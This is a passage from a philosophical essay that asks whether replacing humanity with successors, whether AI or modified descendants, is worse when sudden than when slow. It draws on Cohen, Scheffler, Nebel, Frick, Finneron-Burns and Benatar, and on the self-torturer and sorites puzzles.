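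Chalmers mentions another particular thing with a history, the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. He says it is natural to call the result the same ship, and plausible even if the work takes days or minutes, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. But he thinks this is in some sense a question about words, and that questions about a person's survival are deeper. If Dave dies, there may be nobody left who was once Dave and can still see or feel anything.

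Humanity seems more like the ship in this respect. If we knew everything about our successors' abilities, feelings, ancestry and upbringing, it is hard to see what further fact could settle whether they were "really" humanity, or why the answer should change how we felt about them. It would be better to ask which of their relations to us are worth having, and whether those relations take time to form.

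### Does inheritance need time?

Descent, upbringing and inheritance all take time. Raising a child takes years, and so does absorbing a culture. A defender of slow change could therefore admit that duration doesn't matter in itself but say that humanity needs it to survive.

The philosopher Johann Frick gives a reason to think that inheritance matters. In a case that Finneron-Burns describes, humans continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the people before it. Frick says that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Even if these generations followed one another for ten million years, with human bodies and genes throughout, humanity in his sense would not benefit, so duration is not enough to preserve it.

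Inheritance may not need much time. Raising a child takes about twenty years, or perhaps fifty if people haven't fully taken over a tradition until they have taught it to someone else. Even a sudden replacement can include several decades of overlap, long enough for humans to raise their successors, tell them stories and argue with them. If humans did so, the replacement would preserve more of what Frick values than ten million years of generations who had never heard of one another.

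The defender could reply that upbringing works only if parents and children are similar enough. A child who doesn't feel fear or grief may learn the words of a funeral service without seeing the point of it. If the successors differ greatly from us, it might take several generations of intermediate beings, each similar enough to its parents to understand them and to its children to teach them. This is probably the best argument that slow change preserves something that sudden change would lose, and it counts against a replacement this century.

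The time such a replacement would need depends on how much children can differ from their parents. In the model of retained traits, 175 years is enough if half the traits must carry over, and 1,100 years if 90% must. A much slower change would make upbringing only slightly easier and give the successors far more time to forget us. People still read works that are 2,400 years old, so successors who took over within 1,100 years might well read ours, but it is doubtful that anyone would still have a copy after ten million years.

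The need for inheritance is also no reason to prefer a later date. If a sudden replacement begins in ten million years, the humans alive then will have the same few decades to raise their successors and the same difficulty making themselves understood.

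## If each generation accepts the next, is the whole change acceptable?

Some people who oppose replacing humanity with AI would accept a very gradual improvement of our species, even if no humans remained at the end. On one version of this view, the change is acceptable if each generation descends from the one before and approves of the one after, and if no single moment marks the replacement. People who hold this view prefer their own kind as they prefer their own families, and they wouldn't swap their relatives for kinder and cleverer strangers. They needn't think humans are better than machines.

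One example from the debate involves two possible futures for chimpanzees. In one, they slowly evolve into something like us. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llama future seems worse, at least for the chimps, but the two futures differ in several ways. The llamas aren't the chimps' descendants, the chimps never agreed to the change, and they die out within a single chimp lifetime. We need to vary these differences separately to see which one matters.

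### Descent, approval and slowness

In one replacement that meets every condition, parents freely choose tiny genetic improvements for their children over ten million years, until their descendants are no longer human.

We can now remove descent by imagining parents who raise children who differ from them only slightly but carry none of their genes, perhaps because someone wrote the children's genomes on a computer. Adoptive parents already raise children who aren't their genetic descendants, and few people would call those children lesser heirs. If the parents love and teach their children in the ordinary way, shared genes seem to add little.

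Suppose instead that the change happens through descent, but quickly. Parents make all the same improvements within a century, so each of four generations knowingly has children very unlike itself. One worry is that parents couldn't understand such children well enough to approve of them. That is a good reason for caution, but it makes slowness valuable only because it helps people give informed approval. Someone who edited her own genes one at a time, and stopped to reflect after every edit, might understand what she was doing even if she finished within a few years.

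The final case keeps descent and slowness but removes approval. For ten million years, a government makes tiny changes to every embryo while parents protest. Hardly anyone who accepted the original case would accept this one, so approval seems to matter most.

But a change can be acceptable without anyone's approval. *Homo erectus* never approved of us, and few people think our evolution wronged anybody. People also can't approve of individual steps that are too small to notice, though they might approve of a programme that produces them. Perhaps we accept our own evolution because nobody decided on it, and object only when somebody imposes a change on people who don't want it.

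Asking whether "each generation" approves also treats a generation as if it were one person. A replacement leaves no humans, so every family that wants unmodified children must eventually give in or die out. A single self-sustaining community of holdouts, no bigger than a town, could prevent the replacement. It is hard to believe that 400,000 generations would pass without such a community unless somebody pressured the holdouts. The pressure might be well meant. If modified children lived much better lives, their parents might come to see having an unmodified child as cruel.

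### Three kinds of approval

Suppose that everyone does freely approve at every step. It still isn't clear that the whole change has anyone's approval, because there are three kinds of approval to consider:

- Stepwise approval: each generation approves of the next.
- Retrospective approval: the last generation approves of the changes that produced it.
- Long-range approval: the first generation would approve of the last.

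A replacement can have stepwise and retrospective approval without long-range approval. Let *A*(*i*, *j*) mean that generation *i*, judging by its own values, approves of generation *j*. Stepwise approval means that *A*(1, 2), *A*(2, 3) and so on up to *A*(*n* − 1, *n*) all hold. Long-range approval means that *A*(1, *n*) holds. This would follow from stepwise approval if approval were transitive, meaning that approving of a generation required approving of every generation it approves of.

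If every generation used the same standard and approved only of children at least as good as itself, the first generation would approve of the last. But values can change, so generation 2 may approve of something in generation 3 that would appal generation 1. Even if values stay the same, parents may approve of children who are slightly less kind than they are. Over many generations, these small declines could produce descendants who aren't kind at all, whom the first parents might not accept.

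The last generation's approval doesn't show that the whole change is acceptable, because the change shaped the people who approve of it. If a drug made everyone who took it glad to have done so, their gladness would be poor evidence that it was good for them. Still, unlike the first generation, the last knows what its life is like. People often end up grateful for changes they dreaded when they were younger, and sometimes they were wrong to dread them.

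Descendants can also regret a change that their ancestors approved. The first generation might be delighted by the idea of descendants who never need to sleep, but those descendants might read about dreams and feel cheated.

### Giving up ten traits

Suppose the first generation values ten human traits and gives them scores from 1 to 10. A taste for small talk scores 1, music scores 5 and love scores 10. Each generation can give its children ten more years of healthy life if it removes one of their traits. The first generation scores ten extra years at 4.5, so it removes small talk for a net gain of 3.5.

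If later generations kept the same scores, the trades would soon stop. The fifth generation would refuse to give up music, worth 5, for extra years worth 4.5. But people who grow up without some of the traits may care less about the ones they have left. Suppose every generation ranks the traits in the same order but gives the lowest-ranked remaining trait a score of 1. Then each generation makes the trade and gains 3.5 by its own scores, and after ten trades all ten traits are gone.

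The table gives the result by the first generation's scores.

| Number of trades | Value of extra years | Value of lost traits | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | +3.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | +8 |
| 8 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 | −10 |

The first generation would have liked its descendants to stop after four trades, and would have preferred no trades to ten. The last generation lives a century longer than we do and loves nobody, and it may well pity us for dying so young. So the change has stepwise and retrospective approval but not long-range approval.

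The table is the same whether the ten trades take 250 years or ten million, and whether they begin now or in the remote future. Slowness might even make the problem worse, since people who lose one trait every million years are unlikely to remember what they have traded away.

### The paradox of the heap

Two puzzles in philosophy concern small steps that lead to a strange result. The older is the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox, which is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding another never seems to create one, which leads to the absurd conclusion that even a million grains don't make a heap.

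The puzzle needs a series of things in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first and false of the last. Generations of a slowly changing species fit this description. We are human, and any child of human parents seems to be human, so our descendants in 400,000 generations must be human too, whatever they are like.

Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument about the heap contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Some believe there is a sharp boundary between heaps and smaller collections, but that we can't know where it lies. Others think that in borderline cases there is no fact about whether something is a heap. On both views, a million grains make a heap. Likewise, humanity can end even if nobody can say which generation was the last.

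The requirement that no single moment should mark the replacement is therefore a weak safeguard. Even a change that turned our descendants into mindless grazing animals could meet it.

People can also draw a line where there is no natural boundary. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, describes an example by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to bring cases to trial "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to turn a reasonable delay into an unreasonable one. Courts must still let one defendant go and try another whose delay is one day shorter, because otherwise they would have to tolerate delays of any length. A society that wanted to limit genetic change could draw an equally arbitrary line for the same reason.

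### The self-torturer

The other puzzle comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and adjacent settings feel exactly the same to him. Each week he can raise the setting by one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently lower it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the case, he can also try all the settings each week before deciding, so he knows what the highest ones feel like.

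At every setting, he prefers to go up by one, since he gains $10,000 and feels no difference. If he always follows this preference, he ends up with $10 million and excruciating pain, and would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer's puzzle is just the paradox of the heap again. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that it is, because the early increases are clearly worth the money, the late ones clearly aren't, and the boundary between them is vague. Asgeirsson disagrees, because the self-torturer can judge each increase separately. Only a long chain of reasoning leads us to accept that 500,000 grains don't make a heap, whereas at setting 700 the man can check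 for himself that the next increase will bring him $10,000 and no extra pain he can notice.

A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), suggests that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree and isn't vague. Money also brings less benefit the more of it a person has, so the first few increases could be worth accepting even if a larger number were not. The ten-trait example is similar, since the first four trades are improvements by the first generation's scores and the other six are not.

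Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, imagine that each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer. A smoker may reasonably think that the pleasure of the next cigarette is worth the risk, and the choice is the same every time, but a lifetime of such choices makes cancer very likely. Genetic changes could carry the same sort of risk, so a series of decisions that each generation could defend might still end in disaster. If each of 400,000 generations accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of accidentally destroying its descendants' capacity for consciousness, the chance of keeping that capacity throughout would be less than 2%.

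The self-torturer is a better model for gradual replacement than the sorites paradox, which is about whether a word applies. People who would mind the loss of love in the ten-trait example would mind it just as much if their descendants were still called human. Their problem is the same as the self-torturer's, because each step looks like a gain but the total is a loss.

But the self-torturer is one man, who suffers at the end and wishes he had stopped. In a lineage, different people make each choice, and the last of them may have no regrets. To make the cases more alike, we could suppose that the device also changes the man's feelings, so that at setting 1,000 he enjoys the current and is glad to have the money. It is then much less clear that anything has gone wrong, although at setting 0 he would have been horrified by the prospect of ending up this way.

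The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related exception for people who change so much that they have no lasting concerns. They may be unable to avoid making inconsistent choices over time, whereas the usual puzzle is about someone whose choices harm his own lasting concerns. Generations spread over ten million years may also share no lasting concerns. If so, we can't call the lineage irrational, as we might call the self-torturer. We can only say that its first members would have hated the result, and ask whether their opinion should count.

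### Can one generation bind the rest?

Quinn advises the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more increase will look attractive when he gets there. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he doesn't need an exact point, because he wants a life relatively free of pain and can achieve that by stopping anywhere within a certain range.

A lineage can't take Quinn's advice in the way a person can. A person who keeps to a plan is following his own decision. But if the first generation decided there should be only four trades, the fifth would have to give up something it wanted because of a decision its great-great-grandparents had made.

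Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had a right to bind later ones. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and argued that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because he calculated that most of the adults who had made it would be dead by then. On this view, approval by the people alive at the time may be all the legitimacy a change can have, since neither the dead nor people who don't exist yet can consent to it.

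It is too much to require that the first generation would have approved of the whole change. Most Europeans in 1300 would have condemned a society that let people choose or abandon their religion. If a change were acceptable only when distant ancestors would have approved of it, we would have to regret much of what we now consider moral progress.

We could ask instead whether the first generation would approve if it heard all the later generations' reasons. Someone from 1300 might come to accept religious freedom after learning about Europe's wars over doctrine. In the ten-trait example, the later generations have no such reasons to offer. They stopped caring about love because they had grown used to living without so much else, not because they discovered that it was worthless. Philosophers call this value drift, a change in what people value that doesn't come from better reasoning. Asking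 whether the first generation would approve of the reasons is a more promising test than a veto, but the last generation would find it hard to apply to itself, since it would presumably believe that its reasons were excellent.

Jefferson's principle can also support the other side. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including that of earlier generations over later ones. When people use contraception for selective breeding, he observed, one generation decides what the next will be like without asking it. Each generation normally limits the power of its ancestors by changing what it inherits from them. But if one age learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be subject to that age. They might have wonderful machines,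 but their ancestors would have decided how they would use them.

If Lewis is right, altering descendants can constrain them more than any law. Jefferson's contemporaries could repeal a law they disliked, but people whose ancestors had removed their desire to be free would never try to regain their freedom. So someone who believes no generation should rule later ones has a reason to object to remaking them, as well as a reason not to forbid them to change.

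Parents can't avoid shaping their children. Lewis accepted this, but he distinguished old birds teaching young ones to fly from a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The distinction suggests that parents may pass on what they live by, but should be wary of designing children to suit somebody else's plan.

This gives us a reason to prefer slow replacement even if duration has no value in itself. In a sudden replacement, one or two generations decide what all their successors will be like, whereas in a slow one, 400,000 generations each have a small share of that power, and any of them can refuse to continue. The advantage disappears if the founders of a slow programme fix its outcome and design their descendants to bring it about. Sharing the decision among so many generations may also lead to a result that none of them would have chosen.

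People could reduce this risk without giving orders to their descendants. They could preserve unmodified genomes and detailed records of how they lived, and protect any communities that preferred not to change. Later generations could then compare themselves with the first generation as well as with their parents, and restore a lost trait if they missed it. This wouldn't help people who had lost the capacity to miss anything, so it would be sensible to compare often.

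If humanity is replaced slowly, the first generation dies before the last one exists, so no one can ask the first what it thinks of the last. But someone who was a small child when a sudden replacement began could meet the final generation in her old age and tell them whether this was what she had wanted.

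## Does attachment to what exists count more against sudden change?

People can approve of a change and still regret what they lose, as when a family replaces its old house with a better one and misses the old one for years. Conservatism about value is the view that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. If this view is correct, we have a reason to keep humanity. We might also have a stronger reason to resist a sudden replacement than a slow one, in which each generation gives up very little.

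### Cohen's statue

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues that we can value something as the particular thing it is, and not just for the value it contains. In one of his examples, someone happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. The world now has more beauty in it, but Cohen thinks the person has mistreated the first statue by seeing it as a mere container for beauty. He also thinks a thing can have special value for someone because of her relation to it, as her grandmother's ring might. Finally, he thinks we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve them.

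Cohen's bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of the same name, expresses them as a formula. We should replace *x* with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Here *x* and *y* stand for the value each thing contains, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight we give to *x* because it already exists. If humanity is worth 100 and the extra weight is 10, successors worth 105 should not replace us, but successors worth 115 should. Cohen gives no figure for the extra weight. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far we should act on the conservative principle when it conflicts with other principles.

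Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not just about their value, but doubts that this is enough to justify the bias toward what exists. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquire another of hers that you value for the same reason. You care about the dresses for their own sake, yet it isn't obvious that you have much to regret.

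It is also unclear what a peaceful replacement would destroy, since nobody dies early and the successors take the place of humans who never exist. Cohen's bias therefore counts against the replacement only if humanity is itself a valuable thing, distinct from its members. This isn't far-fetched, because Cohen wanted to preserve institutions as well as statues. One of his favourite examples was All Souls College in Oxford, which has outlived all its early fellows.

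Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may not need Cohen's principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as a source of value. The statue's replacement would be more beautiful but have no history. If humanity's history also adds to its value, and a longer history adds more, then losing humanity in ten million years would be a greater loss than losing it now.

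### Attachment, final value and loyalty

Scheffler has his own version of conservatism. He thinks valuing something involves seeing reasons to preserve it, so it would be odd to say you value a friendship but don't mind whether it lasts. As Nebel explains the view, we do have these reasons if the thing is worth valuing. On this view, valuing also requires attachment, and we can't be attached to something that doesn't exist yet. We might come to value our successors as much as we value humanity, but we can't do so now.

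Scheffler thinks the reason to preserve something depends on somebody's attachment to it, while Cohen thinks it depends only on the thing's existence and value.

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the Survival of Humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to capacities such as language, moral thought and the appreciation of art. He thinks the right response to this value is to keep humanity going, not to create as many people as possible. Similarly, conservationists want tigers to survive as a species but don't usually want as many tigers as possible.

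Frick can therefore explain why someone might prefer a small population that lasts a long time to a large one that soon disappears, even if the total well-being is the same. He can also explain why replacement would be a loss even if the successors were happier. But his argument doesn't require humans to stay in charge or remain numerous, so one self-sustaining town of humans in a world of successors might satisfy it.

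In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams defends favouring human beings simply because they are human. Critics often compare this preference to racism. Williams replies that people openly treat "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, whereas racists usually feel they must justify their preference with some other claim about the people they despise. He also thinks we can favour humans without believing that they matter from a cosmic point of view.

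Williams imagines that wise and benevolent aliens arrive on Earth and conclude, perhaps correctly, that things would go better without us. He thinks some people would want to help them, and that the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?" Shiller thinks we should make way for better beings. A possible answer, following Williams, is that a human being could accept all of Shiller's arithmetic and still refuse to make way.

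The answer is not fully satisfying, because people fighting for an unjust cause can ask the same question. It also works best when there are two sides, but in a peaceful replacement the successors may be people's own adopted children, and a mother asked to choose between her child and her species may well choose the child.

### Distance in time

Frick's reason to preserve humanity is just as strong in the distant future. If humanity has final value now, it will presumably still have it in ten million years, and ending it then would destroy the same kind of thing. He has a reason to prefer a later replacement, because humanity would last longer, but no reason to mind the replacement less when it happens.

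Williams's loyalty should also extend to humans in the remote future, since they will be just as human as we are. It may not extend to our descendants after millions of years of slow change, but that would be because they were no longer like us. Someone could reject very different beings who arrived next year for the same reason.

Scheffler's reason can apply even to a replacement ten million years from now. We are not acquainted with the people who will live then, but we are acquainted with humanity, and someone who values a thing normally wants that same thing to survive. Knutzen describes the object of attachment in Scheffler's account as a form of life, with its own culture and history. If human life goes on much as it does now until then, a sudden replacement will destroy what people value today. But if culture has become unrecognisable long before, today's attachments give people little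 reason to mind what happens to it.

Suppose successors are certain to replace humanity, and we can choose only when. Bader isn't sure what Cohen would say about this case, but thinks Cohen might have to be indifferent about the timing. Bader notes that Cohen's "existing" things include those that will exist whatever we decide, as well as those that exist now, so the successors deserve protection too. Cherishing humanity would be a reason to delay the replacement, but cherishing the successors might be a reason not to delay it.

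### Many small losses

One argument for treating slow change differently from sudden change is that each generation loses less. People grow attached to the world they find. If that world changes imperceptibly during their lives, they lose almost nothing they care about, and their children grow attached to a slightly different world. In a sudden replacement, the last few human generations would lose nearly everything they care about at once.

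A library with 400,000 books could replace its collection slowly or quickly. If each generation of librarians exchanges one book for a better one, none of the original books is left after 400,000 generations. If each generation exchanges 100,000, none is left after four. A librarian who has discarded one book has little reason to feel sorry, but one who has discarded 100,000 might well be upset, even if she approves of the new ones.

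However, the original library is gone in both versions, and it contained the same books in each. There could still be a serious loss in the slow version even if nobody felt one. If each discarded book counts as one unit of loss, the total is 400,000 units at either speed.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on why we have reason to preserve things. If Cohen is right, the loss of a valuable thing is what counts, and the thing is lost just as completely if it disappears over many generations. On Scheffler's view, the reasons belong to people who are attached to the thing. If he is right, losses may not add up over generations, because there may be nobody left who minds by the time the last original book goes.

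Nebel raises a problem for Scheffler's view that also counts against this defence of slow change. He thinks we have reason to prevent the destruction of great works of art even if nobody appreciates them. If our descendants gradually lost interest in music over a million years, and then lost the ability to hear it, no generation would have to give up anything it loved. Many people would still regard the disappearance of music as a loss, and might think it was worse because nobody cared.

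Nebel also considers reasons to restore things. If All Souls College suddenly became a Christian rock label, its fellows would have reason to change it back, though this reason might fade as people grew attached to the label. Similarly, some successors who had known humans could want to bring them back after a sudden replacement, but during a slow one there might never be a time when anybody wanted to undo the latest change. So slow change causes less distress, partly because it leaves fewer people who would want to reverse it.

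Cohen's principle can even justify a sudden change while ruling out a gradual one. Suppose humanity is worth 100, its successors will be worth 150, and the extra weight for an existing thing is 10. A direct replacement gains 50, which is more than 10, so it would be justified. If the same improvement takes a thousand equal steps, each step gains only 0.05. If every new form of humanity counts as a separate valuable thing with its own extra weight of 10, each generation should refuse the next step.

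It seems strange to allow a leap but forbid every step along the way. One way to avoid this is to say that a small step replaces a thousandth of what exists, so the extra weight for that part is only 0.01. Both the leap and each step are then justified. On this version, Cohen's principle gives the same answer at every speed, so it doesn't count more against sudden change.

### The reversal test

People who object to a sudden replacement may simply be showing status quo bias, which economists usually consider irrational. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) describes experiments in which people choose an option more often when told it is the current arrangement, even if they are only choosing the colour of a car.

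Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. If someone opposes a change in one direction, we ask whether she would favour a change in the opposite direction. If she opposes both, she needs to explain why the present state is better than either. Their example was people who object to technology that would make humans more intelligent. Hardly any of them would like humans to be less intelligent, so they must think our current level is about right. It would be quite a coincidence if evolution had produced the best possible level. Someone who can't explain why the present state is better may just be used to it, although Nebel stresses that failing the test is evidence of irrationality, not proof.

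We can apply the test to the speed of replacement. Suppose a woman objects to humanity being replaced in a century but is content for natural selection to do it in ten million years. We can ask her whether a hundred million years would be better still. If she says yes, she should presumably welcome technology that slowed or stopped our evolution. If she says no, she needs to explain why the natural speed happens to be about right.

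Some explanations are good. Nebel's list includes transition costs, like those the United States would face if it adopted the metric system. A society whose children differed greatly from their parents would have to redesign its schools, hospitals and laws, with little time to correct mistakes. These are reasons to avoid a replacement within a century, but much weaker reasons to prefer ten million years to ten thousand, because ten thousand years already gives people 400 generations to adjust.

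Nebel thinks Cohen's principle can partly defend people who fail the test. Someone who wants neither more nor less intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life, and that we have reason to preserve these even if they aren't the best possible. He considers this preference rational, though other reasons may outweigh it. *Warrants to conserve (2021)* offers a defence that avoids status quo bias altogether, arguing that some things have features that make them worth conserving, whether or not anybody is used to them.

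Nebel's reply works less well for speed. Making people either more or less intelligent would change what exists, whereas speeding up a replacement would destroy existing things sooner and slowing it down would preserve them for longer. A conservative therefore has some reason to slow the change down whatever its present speed, even if the change comes from natural selection. Someone who opposes a sudden replacement for this reason should also be sorry that humanity will slowly evolve into something else, and if she isn't, conservatism can't explain why.

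She might answer that change is part of what humanity is. Nebel thinks we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing forever, since such things are meant to disappear. But it might still be bad for the drawing if somebody washed it away before the artist intended. Similarly, freezing human evolution might not preserve humanity as it really is, while replacing humanity this century might cut it short. This would justify treating gradual and sudden change differently. But humanity has no artist who decided how long it should last, and Lenman denies that its history has any proper length. Even if change is part of our nature, it isn't clear that our nature requires it to happen at a particular speed.

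Nebel also suggests that it may be reasonable to compare each option with the way things are now rather than rank all the options against each other. Our descendants halfway through a slow change would then have a different starting point, and could reasonably prefer their own kind to ours. This may be why nobody would object along the way. But if we are choosing today, our starting point is humanity as it is, and the successors at the end of the slow change differ from it as much as those at the end of the sudden one.

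Nebel warns that people can easily give existing things too much weight or use the principle as an excuse. He thinks harm and injustice usually matter more, and that the principle gives us no reason to preserve them. For example, a conservative would not need to miss human cruelty if it gradually declined.

### Unfinished work

There may be another reason to want humanity to continue for now. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it is exciting and some of our long-term endeavours are unfinished. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this remark into an argument.

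Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value. Art has perpetuation-value: it is worth continuing but has no final goal for artists to reach. Science also has progress-value, because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to that goal. If humanity ended now, scientists would have got only part of the way. Scheffler's reasons for preserving a culture would apply even if the culture never developed further, whereas Knutzen values the development itself.

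Knutzen thinks only some unfinished tasks are reasons to keep humanity going. We ought to feed everyone who is hungry, but Knutzen doesn't consider this such a reason, because nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be one. Knutzen doesn't think the value of such a discovery depends entirely on making people happier. Discovering a single theory of all physical forces would be a meaningful achievement even if it left future people no better off.

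Lenman claims that history has no plot for an early end to spoil. One way to challenge this is to point out that scientists have goals, even if history as a whole has none. If their work is worth finishing, an end that comes before they finish it is worse from an impartial point of view, not only for the disappointed scientists.

The argument also explains why a date in the remote future might be less troubling. Suppose people need another 5,000 years to finish all the work of this kind. If humanity disappeared without successors in a century, 98% of that work would remain undone, but if it disappeared in ten million years, the work would have been complete for 9,995,000 years. Knutzen accepts that humanity could run out of important projects, and then this argument would give no reason to prolong humanity's existence. People may start new projects, but they might have none left to finish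 after ten million years.

Even if humanity were replaced suddenly and soon, its successors could finish the work. Knutzen compares science to a relay race, in which the whole team wins even though only one runner crosses the finishing line. Knutzen writes about humans, but it is hard to see why a machine that had learned physics from human teachers couldn't continue their work. If successors worked ten times as fast as humans, they would finish the remaining 4,900 years' worth of work in 490 years. Someone who cared only about completing it would then want the replacement to happen soon.

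Successors would also need to want to finish the work, and they might find our questions dull or care about other things. In a slow replacement that starts now, only 0.05% of the change would have happened after 5,000 years, so the people who finished the work would be almost exactly like us. After a sudden replacement, nearly all the work would be left to very different beings, and humans might have only a few decades to interest them in it.

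## Who is harmed by a sudden replacement, and who by a slow one?

A replacement that involves no killing can still harm the people who live through it. Their projects may be cut short, and those who want human children may be unable to have them. Schools, laws and habits may change faster than people can adapt, and the decision may be made before most of them have had a say. If the change disrupts farms and hospitals, some people will die early.

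Some of these harms depend more on warning than on duration. If everybody knew that a sudden replacement would begin in 200 years, nobody alive at the announcement would have to give up a planned child, and societies would have time to prepare. The last human generation would still have no human children, but it would never have expected any. Scheffler would still expect its members to lack confidence in their projects. A slow change that nobody foresaw could leave people less prepared. So someone who objects only that people need time to adapt should ask for long notice, which even a sudden replacement can have.

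### Who could complain?

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent a great many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatise them in other ways, for instance by leaving them in despair.

She assesses these reasons using T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which someone can reject a principle only because of what it would do to some individual. Nobody can reject it on behalf of the universe, or by adding up many people's small complaints into a large one. The first reason fails because people who never exist have no complaints, and the second because the end of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any particular person. That leaves only the harms to existing people, some of which they can accept voluntarily.

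The table applies her account to the four cases, assuming that nobody has asked for the change.

| Case | Who could complain | What about |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and soon | Many people alive now | Childlessness, distress, projects cut short |
| Sudden and remote | Many people alive in ten million years | The same |
| Slow and starting now | Probably nobody | – |
| Slow and starting in the remote future | Probably nobody | – |

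The two sudden cases are equally wrong on this account, provided that contractualism protects future people as well as people alive today. Someone who built a device now that would sterilise everybody in ten million years would wrong its victims as much as if it took effect tomorrow. The date affects only how much people dread the replacement, since one this century would frighten people now, while hardly anyone would fear a remote one until it came close.

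In the slow cases, each generation has children almost exactly like itself, so nobody has much to complain about. This fits the common reaction to slow and sudden change, but only because the sudden change in the table is assumed to be unwelcome. If everyone wanted the sudden change and nobody suffered, a contractualist would object to it no more than to ten million years of evolution.

The account also permits too much, at least for anyone who thinks the outcome matters. If humans changed imperceptibly slowly into mindless grazing animals, perhaps no generation would ever have a serious complaint. Finneron-Burns can still regret such an ending, because contractualism covers only what people owe one another, not everything worth caring about. Slow replacement could therefore still be bad even if, on this account, it wrongs nobody.

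### Speed and force

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines scientists detecting an enormous alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander thinks that if we could defeat them with a trick such as a computer virus, we should. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would take our side.

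Alexander doesn't think this is a prejudice. He says it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He objects to the aliens because they would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. Similarly, he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't want to replace us by force.

The fleet is both fast and violent, so we need to vary speed and violence separately. Suppose the aliens instead seized one valley every decade, drove out or killed whoever lived there, and took 50,000 years to occupy the planet. Most generations of humans would never meet an alien, but the replacement would violate the same rights, and few people would think the slow pace excused it. Now suppose friendly aliens arrived tomorrow, asked for nothing, and were such good company that people gradually lost interest in having human children.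 Humanity would disappear within a couple of centuries without anyone's rights being violated.

Alexander tells a story much like the second one. AIs and humans live together peacefully, some humans merge with machines, and the machines eventually set off to colonise the galaxy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they find robots more fun than real relationships. He considers this the optimistic story, but he also wants successors to be conscious, to exist as distinct individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy, so the absence of force is not enough for him. It also isn't obvious where force begins. A company that designed irresistible robot partners to reduce the human population would threaten nobody, but it would hardly let people make up their own minds.

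### A voluntary end to births

A replacement could be sudden without being forced if everyone agreed to stop having human children and to raise successors instead. Nobody would die early, and on Finneron-Burns's account nobody would have grounds for complaint.

A sudden end to births that was truly voluntary would probably not end humanity, because it is hard to imagine everyone agreeing to it. A town's worth of holdouts would again be enough to keep humanity going, and if one person in 100,000 refused, there would be 80,000 of them. About a quarter of the people alive are under fifteen and too young to consent to anything so serious, so the agreement would have to leave them free to change their minds later.

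People might also go along with a slow replacement reluctantly. A couple who wanted a child might decide against one because that child would have no human friends, and each such decision would give the next couple more reason to do the same. These decisions would be free in the sense that nobody had threatened anyone, but many of the couples would have preferred a world where other people were still having children.

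Slow decline faces the same problem of approval across many generations, but it has an advantage if the last generation is tiny. A thousand people, unlike eight billion, can all meet, argue and vote, so it is at least possible that every one of them has chosen to be the last.

### Benatar and the last generations

Benatar wants humanity to die out because he believes coming into existence is always a harm. But in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he also takes seriously how dying out would affect the last people alive. If births stopped at once, they would grow old together, with fewer and fewer younger people to grow food and look after them. He therefore considers a phased extinction, in which people keep having some children for a while so that the population falls more gradually.

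On Benatar's view, phasing humanity out slowly does harm, because parents harm the people in each extra generation by creating them. He thinks creating them could be justified, if at all, only if it spared others much greater suffering. Like Lenman, he points out that some generation must be the last, so postponing the end only passes the last generation's hardship on to a later one, after more people have come into existence.

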